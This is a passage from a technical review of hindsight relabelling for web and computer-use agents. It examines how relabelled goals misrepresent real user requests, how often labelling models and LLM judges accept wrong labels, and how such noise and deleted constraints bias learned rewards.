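Newer evidence is patchy. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) sorts the tasks that participants chose to give a web agent. Many were the usual searches, purchases and appointments, but some participants had the agent coordinate several AI tools or tested it with malicious input. Exploring one site at a time is unlikely to produce such tasks. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that existing studies focus on US-based platforms and offer little evidence from Chinese ones. *The Shift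 to Agentic AI* (2026) analyzes Codex, OpenAI's agent, and treats OpenAI's own staff as a preview of how people may use agents once they are cheap and familiar, but warns that these workers aren't typical today. Different groups of users probably make different mixes of requests, so there is probably no single mix for relabelled goals to match.

### Why labels differ from requests

Some of the mismatch comes from the choice of sites, but labelling a finished recording adds its own distortions.

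A relabelled goal can contain details that the user would learn only at the end. One instruction in the NNetNav data asks the agent to join a forum discussion about intraday trading in a post titled "Swings and roundabouts". A person who wanted to discuss trading wouldn't know the title of the post. Because the instruction includes it, the agent only has to locate that post and gets no practice at choosing one.

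In a demonstration by Yang and colleagues, a user wanted to fly from Boston to San Diego for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, preferably late at night, nonstop and cheaply. The user gave no dates, so the agent looked up the conference first. It later found that overnight flights a day earlier were much cheaper. A model labelling that recording would probably put the dates in the instruction because the agent had typed them. The new instruction would be accurate, but it would remove the part of the task that needed judgment.

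A relabelled goal can include specific names and details and still be realistic, if the user would have known them before the agent started. NNetNav's example about Eric Bailey's contributions to a code project is realistic because a colleague would know his name. The recording usually doesn't show whether the user would have known a detail beforehand.

Labels also tend to leave out constraints, because a recording shows only what the agent did and not the alternatives a constraint would have ruled out. If the agent opened a 12-dollar mug, the recording fits "under 15 dollars", "under 50 dollars" and no budget at all. One NNetNav instruction is for a kitchen utensil organizer "within a certain budget", which reads more like a description of a request than a request. The Comet study's example of an email task is to unsubscribe from all promotional emails that arrive more than twice a month.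 An explorer might well unsubscribe from three newsletters, but nothing in its recording would suggest that rule.

AgentHER removes constraints by design when a run has violated one. In an example from ToolBench, the user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with vegan menus that was open after 9 pm on Sundays. The agent found no such place. The new instruction asked for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, plus its rating and opening hours. Both are things people ask for, but the second is easier. These cases are common, since Ding classifies 30.7% of the WebArena failures and 17.6% of the ToolBench failures as violated constraints. Relabelling them systematically turns demanding requests into undemanding ones. (What a missing constraint does to the reward is a separate matter.)

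Preferences that users never state are even harder to recover. Someone who asks for a flight usually doesn't want a ten-hour layover but rarely says so, and an agent exploring without a traveler in mind has no reason to avoid long layovers.

The third distortion is a bias toward whatever is easy to reach, which comes from both random exploration and NNetNav's pruning. Some of the resulting instructions are realistic, such as changing the language of a profile, since managing settings and profiles makes up 4.3% of Comet requests. But NNetNav also has an instruction to change the language to German and the time zone to Accra, and then view the search results for a forum about art. Each part is feasible, but the combination comes from the order in which the agent happened to click.

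Finally, recordings of clicks are a poor source for requests where the user mainly wants what the agent writes. The three most common Comet tasks are help with exercises (9.4% of requests), summarizing or analyzing research (6.7%), and creating or editing documents (6.6%). If an explorer opens an article and scrolls through it, the recording could be labelled "Summarize this article", but the explorer hasn't written a summary, and the answer that NNetNav adds afterwards is a weak substitute.

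### The case for coverage without realism

Developers of these methods can reasonably reply that no one knows in advance what users will want. Zhai and colleagues treat the target distribution as unknown, and a newly launched site has no logs. Much of what an agent needs to learn also doesn't depend on the request. A date picker works the same way for a conference as for a wedding. Searching or filtering appears in 93% of Comet's flight requests, so an agent that has learned to do this on a flight site has practiced a step that nearly all of them need.

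Experiments partly support this. OS-Genesis had explored only 20 of the 833 apps in the AndroidControl test, but training on its data still raised Qwen2-VL-7B's share of correct actions by about 16 percentage points when the model was given only the overall instruction. Training on task-first data raised it by about 10 points, so most of the gain did not depend on exploration.

Training on a specific site also helps. When Murty and colleagues added NNetNav's live-site data to its data from the copied sites, success rose on 10 of the 13 live sites they tested. On Amazon it rose from 24.4% to 34.1%, and an agent trained only on live data reached 43.9%. The instructions didn't have to match the distribution of the test tasks to produce these gains.

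But the defense covers only skills the agent practiced while exploring. It doesn't apply to a document editor the agent never opened, or to requests that are hard because the agent must weigh several conditions. It also relies on benchmarks, and a higher score on tasks that researchers wrote is good evidence that the agent has learned the interface but weaker evidence that it will satisfy users.

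Developers could use usage data to correct some of the mismatch after collection by reweighting the demonstrations. By the estimate above, a developer who wanted to match Comet's mix would sample NNetNav's travel demonstrations about a third as often and its productivity demonstrations about 1.7 times as often. Reweighting can't add job applications, because NNetNav has none. This is the coverage problem from the theorem behind HSL, and because of it, a broad dataset with the wrong proportions is probably better than a realistic one with gaps.

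### Attempts to steer the tasks

Some newer methods let developers influence which tasks come out of exploration. AgentEvolver, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, does so at two points.

1. The developer provides an environment profile, which lists the things in the environment, their attributes and the operations they allow. For a shop, the profile might list products with prices and colors, and operations such as searching, adding to the cart and returning an order.
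2. A language model explores with this profile in its prompt. It first tries many different parts of the environment, then follows promising paths in more depth.
3. A model receives the exploration record together with a set of "user preferences" and writes a task and a reference solution based on the recorded actions.
4. An agent replays the solution to check that the task is feasible.

The preferences cover difficulty, which depends on how many things, attributes and operations a solution involves, and style, which the developer can describe in a rubric. Neither determines how often each kind of task should occur. Zhai and colleagues say the training distribution emphasizes suitable difficulty and diversity to emulate the unknown target, but a set of tasks can have both and still differ from what users want.

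The environment profile probably has more effect on realism. Zhai and colleagues justify it by noting that users typically need only a subset of what a complex environment offers. If the shop's profile omits returns, the explorer will seldom try one, so how well the tasks match real requests depends on how well the developer knows the customers. Their main benchmarks, AppWorld and BFCL-v3, test API calls rather than clicking through web pages, so it is unclear how well the method would steer a web agent.

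CuES addresses this more directly, since it can use seed goals to steer its exploration toward particular kinds of task. A developer who has real user requests could use them as seeds. If the developer invents the seeds, the tasks will reflect guesses about what users want, much as in task-first collection, although exploration can still correct guesses that turn out to be impossible.

Single episodes tend to produce tasks that stay within one part of an app or join unrelated steps because they happened one after the other. OpenMobile's map of the whole app lets the model combine functions that belong together even if no explorer used them in sequence, such as finding an event in a calendar and then changing its reminder. This makes longer requests more coherent but not more representative, because the map records which screens connect, not how many people visit them. Each map also covers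 only one app, so it doesn't cover requests such as copying a date from an email into a calendar.

A company that already runs an agent could supply what all three methods lack by using its logged requests as seeds or by matching the proportions of tasks to them. It would need its users' consent and would have to keep exploring beyond the logs, since they contain few requests for things the current agent can't do.

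## What mistakes does the labelling model make, and how often?

A relabelled goal can sound like something a user would ask for and still misdescribe the episode. In the best measurement so far, a labelling model got about one label in seven wrong. Adding checks by two models cut the share of wrong labels to about 3%, but a model check in another method left about 13% of labels wrong. The papers on BAGEL, NNetNav and OS-Genesis don't give error rates for their labels. The existing figures mostly count false labels, so they may leave out labels that are true but still mislead an agent.

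### Five kinds of mistake

Suppose the mug episode has a few extra steps. The agent tries to close a banner for gift cards, opens the gift card page by accident and goes back. It searches for "mug", opens the page of the 12-dollar blue mug, puts the mug on the wish list, adds it to the cart and stops. A labelling model could mislabel this episode in five ways.

| Mistake | Label | Problem |
|---|---|---|
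| False result | "Buy the blue mug" | The agent never checked out |
| Unchecked superlative | "Add the cheapest mug to my cart" | The agent never compared prices |
| Invented intent | "Look at the gift cards, then add the blue mug to my cart" | The agent opened the gift cards by accident |
| Partial description | "Find a blue mug" | The agent did more than this |
| Missed side effect | "Add the blue mug to my cart" | The mug is now also on the wish list |

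Only a false result is certain to make the label untrue. The blue mug might be the cheapest, although nothing in the recording shows it. The agent looked at the gift cards and found a blue mug, so a judge that only checks whether the trajectory satisfies the instruction should accept both labels. A judge would reject the last label only if it also treated unrequested changes as failures, as the verifier by Rosset and colleagues does.

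### Where the mistakes come from

NNetNav's labelling model and judge work only from short summaries of each action, so a summary that wrongly records a purchase leads to a false result. They also cannot detect a side effect that the summary omits, such as adding a mug to the wish list, which may change only a small counter at the top of the page.

The same summaries also go into the exploration policy's prompt and into every later check of the episode. If a summary falsely records a purchase, the explorer may move on to something else, and every longer demonstration from that episode can contain the same mistake.

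In OS-Genesis, the problem arises at the judging stage, because GPT-4o sees only the last three screens and has only text for everything before them. That text includes the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrote that it had picked the cheapest mug, that claim is part of the evidence GPT-4o is given.

Models that judge other agents make similar mistakes. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks, the model judge wrongly passed steps when the history looked successful but another window covered the relevant part of the screen. It also wrongly failed steps when the agent had reached the right state and then minimized the window.

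Superlatives are especially hard to verify because they depend on the options the agent didn't choose. *EVIDENT* (2026) measured how often agents' answers go beyond what the agents observed on a website. One GPT-based agent appeared to succeed on 70.0% of the English tasks, but on only 51.4% when the evidence also had to support its answers, so about a quarter of its apparent successes lacked support. These figures describe agents' answers, not labels, but a labelling model that reads an unsupported answer can easily repeat its claim.

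The prompt, as well as missing evidence, can lead the labelling model to invent an intent. NNetNav's prompt requires the model to explain how the trajectory is a valid way to achieve the instruction before writing the instruction, but not to give reasons the instruction might be wrong. It also presents every action as part of carrying out a user's request, which encourages the model to find a purpose for an accidental click. BAGEL's rule that every action must contribute to the instruction probably makes invented intent more likely, although it also discourages partial descriptions.

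Judges are poor at catching labels that describe only part of a trajectory, because they check only whether the trajectory supports what the label says. A label that asks for less is therefore more likely to pass. When AgentHER's new instruction for the restaurant search dropped two of the user's conditions, the judges reasoned that these were "satisfied vacuously".

### How often people found wrong labels

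Murty and colleagues checked BAGEL's demonstrations by hand and removed those that didn't achieve their instructions. The full set had raised the agent's score on the ten MiniWoB++ tasks by 14 points, and removing the wrong ones added another 7. The paper doesn't report how many they removed, and the number can't be inferred from the 7-point gain, because a few bad demonstrations can do a lot of damage if the agent often retrieves them.

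AgentHER has the most careful measurement of these mistakes. Ding sampled 200 relabelled pairs from each benchmark, including pairs that the confidence filter had rejected. Three doctoral students in language processing judged whether each trajectory was a correct and complete demonstration of its new instruction, without knowing the models' confidence scores or the original instruction. Ding took the majority verdict. Fleiss' kappa for the judges' agreement was 0.82 on WebArena, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

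On WebArena, 94.1% of the pairs that passed the labelling model's own confidence score were valid, as were 97.1% of those that also passed the second model. But 38.7% of the rejected pairs were valid too. Converting these percentages into numbers of pairs shows what each check contributed:

| Check | Valid pairs accepted | Wrong pairs accepted | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 29 | 85.5% |
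| Labelling model's own score | 159 | 10 | 94.1% |
| Own score and a second model | 133 | 4 | 97.1% |

Without any check, 14.5% of the labels were wrong, close to the 15.0% that Ding reports for AgentHER without its confidence filter. These runs had already passed the failure detector, so the rate for unselected runs may be higher.

Filtering by the labelling model's own score missed 10 of its 29 mistakes, about a third. Precision was still 94.1% because most labels were already right. The second model apparently caught six more mistakes but rejected 26 valid pairs. Losing those pairs is reasonable if failed runs are plentiful.

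The 2.9% rate of wrong labels may be an underestimate. Each rater spent about three hours on 200 pairs, or less than a minute per pair, which is little time to notice, for example, that an agent never compared prices. Ding also presents the GitLab example as a success, although the agent's answer didn't list the issues that the new instruction asked for. The rate also rests on only four wrong pairs out of 137, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 7%.

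The ToolBench results were similar, with 92.3% of pairs valid after filtering by the labelling model's own score and 96.0% after filtering by both models. Small differences between setups deserve little weight, because some of the published percentages can't be exact. For example, 35.8% of the 32 rejected ToolBench pairs would be 11.5 pairs.

Wei and colleagues found more mistakes in *ANCHOR*, where a model summarizes each trajectory as a task and a verifier checks the final screen against the summary. People who didn't know the verifier's verdicts reviewed 100 trajectories that had passed, and agreed with it on 87 (95% confidence interval 79.0% to 92.2%). They call this the verifier's accuracy, but because all 100 had passed, it is the precision of the accepted data. They describe most of the 13 disagreements as minor, borderline cases. That may be true, but someone might also call a case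 borderline when the agent stopped just before paying and so didn't complete the task.

HSL's 90% rate of correct labels is probably optimistic for web agents, because its prompt describes the valid goals.

### Why a correlation doesn't give an error rate

Sun and colleagues checked OS-Genesis's judge differently. They sampled 100 web and phone trajectories, had people score them from 1 to 5 under the judge's guidelines, and compared the two sets of scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.813 on phones and 0.798 on the web. This measure compares only the order of the scores. If no scores are tied, it is

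$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of trajectory $i$, and $n$ is the number of trajectories.

Suppose people give four trajectories the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and GPT-4o gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is the same, so every $d_i$ is 0 and the correlation is 1. But if a score of 4 or more counts as success, people accept one trajectory and GPT-4o accepts two, so half of the trajectories GPT-4o accepts are failures by the human scores.

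OS-Genesis would tolerate a shift like this fairly well because it doesn't use a cutoff. In the example, the worst trajectory's share of training draws would rise from 10% to 14%. The correlation is therefore relevant to how OS-Genesis uses the scores, but it doesn't show how many trajectories fail to satisfy their instructions. Even a perfect match with the human scores wouldn't show this, because the guidelines allow higher scores for valuable but unfinished attempts.

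Scores from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model used in place of GPT-4o, correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.729 on phones and 0.788 on the web. This is encouraging for developers who want to avoid a proprietary model, but both models could be making the same mistakes.

### How often judges accept failed attempts

Independent tests give a better idea of how far to trust a model's verdict. They use attempts at given tasks rather than relabelled trajectories, but in both cases the model judges whether a trajectory satisfies an instruction.

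For *CUARewardBench* (2025), the Youtu-Agent Team collected 272 desktop trajectories from seven agents. People judged 139 of them successful and 133 failed, counting harmful side effects as failures but not harmless extra clicks. The team then tested seven open models as judges with prompts from earlier work. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes accepted | Precision |
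|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, strict prompt | 16.5% | 77.0% | 82.9% |
| GLM-4.5V, lenient prompt | 29.3% | 92.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, strict prompt | 18.0% | 69.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lenient prompt | 50.8% | 74.8% | 60.8% |

The strict prompt asks the judge to look for redundant steps and the first mistake. With GLM-4.5V as the judge, this prompt nearly halved the share of failures accepted, but the judge also rejected more real successes. A judge with a low false positive rate can still reject most successes. SE-WSM-7B, a model trained to judge computer-use agents, accepted only 9% of failures but also only 20% of successes.

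The team also analyzed 53 wrong verdicts by GLM-4.5V. Reasoning errors caused 36% of them, misread screenshots 30%, misunderstood actions 17% and missing knowledge of the software 15%. In one case, an agent left the last few characters of a line without strikethrough, and the judge didn't notice. In another, the agent magnified the whole screen when the user wanted larger text. Only one verdict, on a task about compressing an image to under 600 KB, was wrong because the screenshots lacked the evidence. So a judge that sees the whole recording mostly makes mistakes about evidence it has. Better inputs would help NNetNav and OS-Genesis, but they wouldn't fix all the labelling errors.

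These open models are from 2025, and the team left out tasks that most agents could do or that none could. Current models may do better, especially on easier episodes.

Rosset and colleagues tested their Universal Verifier on CUAVerifierBench, which has 246 trajectories with human labels. Browserbase contributed 106 of them (*building verifiers for computer use agents*), and Wizwand's *Agreement with outcome human labels on CUAVerifierBench Browserbase OM2W* lists the paper's results on those 106. The Universal Verifier accepted 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes. WebJudge accepted 26% or 40% of the failures, depending on the model behind it. One version of WebVoyager's judge accepted 28%, lower than the paper's headline figure of at least 45%, so the error rate depends on the setup.

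A false positive rate of 8% can still produce a lot of bad data. If $e$ is the share of pairs that are wrong before judging, $f$ is the share of wrong pairs the judge accepts, and $r$ is the share of correct pairs it accepts, then

$$\text{label noise} = \frac{e f}{e f + (1-e)\, r}$$

The published rates imply that only about one in six of the 106 attempts succeeded. With $e = 0.83$, $f = 0.08$ and $r = 0.69$, more than a third of the accepted attempts are failures. AgentHER's labels were much less noisy, even though a third of the wrong ones passed the labelling model's own scoring, because only 14.5% were wrong before filtering. This is an advantage of relabelling, since it's easier to get clean data from labels written to fit each trajectory than from attempts that mostly fail.

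The human labels behind these tests also contain errors. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 of the better trajectories that people had marked successful in AgentRewardBench, an earlier benchmark for judges of web agents. Eight (27%) had failed. In one, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. With only 30 trajectories, the true share could be from about 14% to 44%, but even the low end is far above AgentHER's 2.9%.

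Test scripts tend to make the opposite mistake, rejecting attempts that succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* reviewed attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark, and found no failures among those the scripts had passed. Among those the scripts had rejected, one reviewer found 37 real successes and another found 35, and they agreed on 34. Some tasks had several valid solutions or ambiguous instructions. A judge can therefore look less precise than it is when compared only with scripts.

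*WindowsWorld* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 between its judge and the consensus of two people on 518 intermediate checkpoints from 100 tasks, compared with 0.58 for the Universal Verifier on the 106 trajectories. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but one likely reason for the higher agreement is that a checkpoint covers one specific state, while a verdict on a whole task covers everything the agent did.

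### When one model writes and checks the labels

A judge catches a mistake only if it has evidence or knowledge that the labelling model lacked. NNetNav's judge has neither, because it is the same model and is given the same summaries. For example, the model could wrongly summarize a click on "Proceed to checkout" as a completed order, write the label "Buy the blue mug" and then approve it.

*CUARewardBench* found that adding a different model catches more mistakes than running the same model twice. With the strict prompt, GLM-4.5V alone accepted 22 of the 133 failures as successes. Requiring approval from two runs of GLM-4.5V reduced this to 17, and requiring approval from both GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-32B reduced it to 9. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, they would have accepted only about 4 of the same failures, so some failures probably look like successes to any model. Requiring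 a second approval, from either model, also led to more real successes being rejected.

Ding's results support the same conclusion. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the WebArena labels twice at different levels of randomness, raters found 4.4% of the accepted labels wrong, compared with 2.9% when two different models did the checking. AgentHER's second judge is also given the whole trajectory, whereas the labelling model gets only a list of outcomes, and the judge's prompt tells it not to defer to the labelling model. These differences may matter as much as the change of model.

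A judge can also decline to answer. On recorded trajectories, *VeriCUA* abstains if the recording has no evidence for a requirement, which is the right response to "cheapest" when the agent never looked at other mugs. NNetNav's judge has to give a score. (Treating verdicts like these as true rewards can bias learning, as *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes.)

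The share of NNetNav's labels that were wrong before judging is unknown. Suppose its judge were as good as AgentHER's labelling model at checking its own labels, accepting 34% of wrong ones and 93% of correct ones. If 15% of the labels were wrong before judging, about 6% of the accepted ones would be wrong. If half were wrong, 27% of the accepted ones would be. A high starting rate is plausible, since many exploratory episodes contain no sensible task. Murty and colleagues have published the demonstrations, so people could measure the noise in the final data directly. At the pace of Ding's raters, checking 200 demonstrations would take each person about three hours.

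## How do labelling mistakes change the learned reward, and what reduces them?

Suppose a labelling model writes instructions for 1,000 recorded episodes and gets 700 of them right. About 85% of AgentHER's labels were correct before filtering, but 70% may be realistic for free exploration, where many episodes contain no sensible task. A judge then decides which pairs of instruction and episode enter the training data, and the accuracy of that data depends mostly on how many of the 300 wrong pairs the judge accepts.

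| Judge | Valid pairs kept | Invalid pairs kept | Share of kept pairs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of valid and 20% of invalid pairs | 665 | 60 | 92% |
| Accepts 95% of valid and 60% of invalid pairs | 665 | 180 | 79% |
| Two independent judges, each like the one in the first row | 632 | 12 | 98% |

The judge in the second row tends to miss the same mistakes as the labelling model, as would probably happen if one model both labelled and judged from the same summaries. It keeps 845 pairs, while the better judge keeps 725, so a high acceptance rate can come from a poor judge as well as from good labels.

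The last row is optimistic because it assumes the two judges make unrelated mistakes, which is rarely true. In *CUARewardBench*, a second model accepted 9 of the 22 failures the first had accepted (41%). At that rate, about 25 wrong pairs would pass both judges instead of 12, and 96% of the kept pairs would be valid.

### Random and systematic mistakes

The pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number. Suppose developers train a reward model to predict the judge's verdicts. With enough data, its score for a pair approaches the rate at which the judge accepts pairs like it:

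$$\hat r(g,\tau) \;\longrightarrow\; P(\text{judge accepts} \mid g,\tau)$$

If the judge's mistakes are random, every valid pair scores near 0.95 and every invalid one near 0.20. These scores still rank every success above every failure, and more data makes the ranking more reliable.

Suppose the judge mistakes a full cart for a completed order. For "Buy the blue mug", it accepts 90% of episodes that stop at the cart. It accepts only 70% of real purchases, because the confirmation page doesn't show the mug. The learned reward then ranks stopping at the cart above buying the mug, and more data only makes this wrong ranking more certain. The judge's average error rates could still look good if purchases are rare.

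Imitation learning also suffers more when mistakes are concentrated in one type of task. If 80 of 1,000 demonstrations are wrong and the mistakes are evenly spread, about 8 of every 100 purchase demonstrations stop at the cart, and the agent still mostly learns to check out. If 60 of the 80 mistakes fall among 100 purchase demonstrations, it mostly learns to stop at the cart.

HIGhER's agent coped well with corrupted commands, but the corruption there was random by design. AgentHER has some evidence on model-made mistakes, because Ding trained Qwen2.5-7B on different numbers of failed runs, with one judge and with two:

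| Failed runs processed | Success with one judge | Success with two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| 1,000 | 21.5% | 22.2% |
| 2,000 | 23.9% | 24.7% |
| 3,000 | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| 5,000 | 26.4% | 27.2% |

The gap between using one judge and using two stays at 0.6 to 0.8 points as the data grows, but it should shrink if the extra mistakes that a single judge lets through averaged out. With one judge, the agent needed 5,000 failed runs to match its result with two judges and 3,000 runs. The persistent gap is weak evidence that the mistakes are systematic, since 0.8 points is less than two of the 200 test tasks.

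### Successes without failures

Even if every label were correct, relabelled data would contain only successes. Training a reward model also requires examples of failure, so developers have to get those elsewhere, and the easily available sources are flawed.

One way to create failed examples is to swap instructions between episodes, for example by pairing the mug episode with "Find a lasagna recipe". A reward model can detect this kind of failure from the topic alone, without learning whether the agent finished anything. Swapping also mislabels successes as failures when goals overlap. If half of the episodes in a shop open a product page, half of the swapped pairs for "Open a product page" are mislabelled.

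Another option is to use the pairs that the judge rejected, but in AgentHER about two in five of these were valid.

The best negative examples are failed attempts paired with their original instructions, because such an attempt usually comes close to succeeding. Methods that start from given tasks produce these pairs, but NNetNav doesn't because its explorer starts without an instruction.

The lack of failures also affects agents trained only by imitation. Accurate hindsight labels describe what the agent did, so they rarely produce a demonstration of correctly reporting that a task can't be done. The web agents that Sun and colleagues train can report this with a stop action and the answer "N/A", but an agent trained only on relabelled successes would get almost no practice in using it.

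### How relabeling deletes a rule

Suppose a user asks for a blue mug under 10 dollars, and the agent buys one for 12. The label "Buy the blue mug" is true, and any judge should accept it. But if developers relabel every over-budget purchase this way, the dataset no longer contains an example of breaking a budget.

One possible reward function, A, gives 1 if the agent bought the right item and stayed within the budget, if one was stated. Another, B, gives 1 if the agent bought the right item at any price.

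| Instruction | Price paid | In the data? | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a blue mug under 10 dollars | 8 dollars | Yes, as an original success | 1 | 1 |
| Buy the blue mug | 12 dollars | Yes, after relabeling | 1 | 1 |
| Buy a blue mug under 10 dollars | 12 dollars | No | 0 | 1 |

Only the third pair distinguishes the two rewards, and relabeling has removed it. A pretrained model already has some idea of what a budget is, so it may still learn something close to reward A. But the remaining data doesn't favor reward A, and reward B is simpler. Masking irrelevant actions doesn't help, because the purchase is the relevant action.

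Violated constraints are common, as the types of failure in Ding's data show:

| Type of failure | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete task | 32.4% | 21.0% |
| Violated constraint | 30.7% | 17.6% |
| Wrong result | 17.6% | 23.7% |
| Off topic | 8.1% | 3.8% |
| Hallucination | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tool error | 4.2% | 25.4% |

On WebArena, about 920 of the 3,000 failed runs broke a rule the user had set. AgentHER classifies these as minor mistakes and usually keeps them. Developers would be reluctant to discard these runs because they are among the most useful for training, with a gain of 9.6 points on WebArena, compared with 11.0 for incomplete tasks and 2.0 for tool errors. The overall success rate doesn't show whether the trained agent became worse at following users' rules while improving in other ways.

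AgentHER's preference data restores some of the missing information by marking the original instruction as wrong for that trajectory. However, under the labelling prompt, the new instruction cannot reuse the original request, so the two instructions differ in wording as well as in the missing constraint. Changing only the constraint would isolate the rule better. For example, a team could pair the 12-dollar purchase with "under 15 dollars" as a success and with "under 10 dollars" as a failure.

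OS-Genesis has a different problem because it keeps a failed attempt under its original instruction. If the user sets a 10 dollar limit and the agent spends 12, the attempt might still score 4 out of 5 for being mostly complete. The agent would then learn directly that exceeding the limit is acceptable.

### What wrong labels cost AgentHER

Ding removed or changed parts of AgentHER one at a time, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the resulting data, and tested it on the 200 held-out WebArena tasks. The shares of wrong labels come from human ratings.

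| Version | Wrong labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Language model detects failures, instead of keyword rules | 2.4% | 27.4% |
| Standard version | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| Two checks by the same model | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| One judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| Rules summarize the outcome, instead of a language model | 6.0% | 24.6% |
| No failure detection | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| No confidence filter | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Random instructions | Not measured | 20.4% |
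| Successes only, without AgentHER | None added | 17.8% |

Success falls fairly steadily as the share of wrong labels rises. Removing the confidence filter lowered success by 4.2 points, or about 8 of the 200 tasks, so a half-point difference is one task. The changes may also have affected more than the error rate. For example, rule-based summaries probably lead to vaguer instructions as well as more wrong ones.

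Failure detection helps partly by removing runs in which the agent repeats the same action three or more times. These made up 12.1% of the WebArena failures, and the detector rejected about three quarters of them. The looping runs it kept still added 3.4 points over training on successes alone, compared with 9.5 points for runs without loops.

Ding also gives a formula for how much error the method can tolerate. Let $p$ be the share of accepted pairs that are valid, $\Delta$ the gain that perfect labels would bring, and $\varepsilon$ the harm that wrong labels do, on the same scale:

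$$\text{gain} = p\,\Delta - (1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

The gain is positive as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than $p/(1-p)$ times $\Delta$. The factor $p/(1-p)$ is about 33 with two judges ($p = 0.971$) and 16 with one judge ($p = 0.941$). These limits mean little without an estimate of $\varepsilon$.

The table allows a rough estimate of $\Delta$ and $\varepsilon$. The standard version, with 2.9% wrong labels, gained 8.7 points over successes alone, and the version without a filter, with 15.0%, gained 4.5. Putting these figures into the formula gives a $\Delta$ of about 9.7 points and an $\varepsilon$ of about 25, so a wrong pair does roughly 2.6 times as much harm as a valid pair does good. With these values, the formula predicts a gain of 7.7 points for one judge, and the actual gain was 7.9. It is less accurate for the version without failure detection, where it predicts 7.1 and the actual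 gain was 6.0.

By this estimate, AgentHER's gain would disappear if 28% of its labels were wrong, but its error rate is well below that. The unfiltered labels in the opening example, with 30% wrong, would therefore be slightly worse than using none. Filtering them until 79% were valid would give a gain of about 2 points, compared with about 7 points at 92% and about 9 points at 98%.

The formula fails for random instructions. Nearly all of those pairs must have been wrong, so it predicts a loss of around 25 points, but the agent did 2.6 points better than with successes alone. Random labels don't bias the agent in a consistent direction, and the recordings still contain valid actions on real pages, which also helped BAGEL's agent a little when its instructions were shuffled. The labels that the confidence filter removes are plausible and may often be wrong in the same way, which would explain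 why they do more damage per pair. Such systematic mistakes would violate the assumption in Ding's derivation that the judge's errors are independent.

### A score, a filter or neither

Sun and colleagues compared three ways of training on OS-Genesis data: sampling trajectories by their score from 1 to 5, keeping only complete trajectories, and treating all trajectories equally. Sampling by score gave the best results on tasks that require planning. Compared with equal treatment, keeping only complete trajectories helped slightly on those tasks but lowered performance on tasks where the agent only has to carry out a described step. All three methods still improved the agent on the second kind of task.

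This pattern fits the two training losses, since a failed attempt can be a bad example for the planning loss but still supplies good single steps for the action loss. It might be better to filter the data only for the planning loss and keep everything for the action loss, but the experiment didn't include this. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, because filtering leaves fewer trajectories.

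Adding data of doubtful quality can also make an agent worse. Sun and colleagues' extended task-first baseline had more trajectories than their simple one but sometimes did worse. For example, InternVL2-4B's accuracy on the planning part of AndroidControl fell from 27.4% to 25.0%. On AndroidWorld, though, all three models improved. Shao and colleagues also saw occasional drops when they reproduced these baselines, which they attribute to instructions that didn't match what the agent had done.

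### A second model as judge

Adding a judge from a different model family is the cheapest way to reduce labelling mistakes. AgentHER's second judge added $1.20 and about ten minutes for 3,000 failed runs. Compared with one judge, it lowered the share of runs that became training data from 78.0% to 71.5% and raised success by 0.8 to 1.6 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Ding estimates that relabeling and fine-tuning together cost $7.18, less than the price of 200 new WebArena runs with GPT-4o.

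A second judge can't catch mistakes that both models make. It also can't restore a deleted budget, because it checks one pair at a time and each pair is valid, so the missing rule is apparent only across the whole dataset.

### Carrying out the task again

A stricter test is to have an agent attempt the new instruction and compare the result with the original episode. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that mostly call software tools instead of clicking.

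1. A model explores an environment from a saved starting state. The system records what changed, or what information the model found.
2. A model writes a request for that outcome without describing the steps.
3. The system restores the starting state, and a model carries out the request with the help of a guide extracted from the exploration.
4. If the task changes something, the new run has to end in the same state as the exploration, apart from irrelevant details such as timestamps. If the task is a question, the answer has to rest on the information from the exploration.
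5. Model judges check the new run for consistency, and the system stores it without the guide.

The stored run took place from start to finish, unlike NNetNav's rewritten actions, and it contains few of the explorer's detours. The weak point is the guide, because it comes from the same exploration as the request. Suppose the explorer only put the blue mug in the cart, but the request says "Buy the blue mug". The guide lists the steps as searching for the mug, opening its page and adding it to the cart. If the model follows the guide and stops there, it never buys the mug, but its end state matches the explorer's and the false label passes.

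Without the guide, the model would probably check out, so the end states would differ and the system would reject the label. The same applies to "Add the cheapest mug to my cart", since a model that compared prices might choose a different mug. The guide makes it easier to collect successful runs on difficult tasks, but when it is used, only the judges in step 5 can catch a label that overstates what the run did.

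Yuan and colleagues collected 13,824 demonstrations this way. Training on these alone raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 52.4 to 78.9 on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. But the experiment compares data sources and doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the task.

HATS has an agent follow the new instruction and measures how much of the original recording it reproduces. Shao and colleagues compared recall, the share of the original actions that appear in the new attempt, with precision, the share of the new attempt's actions that appear in the original. They found that recall predicts the trained agent's performance much better, because the usual problem with ambiguous instructions is that the new attempt leaves out steps.

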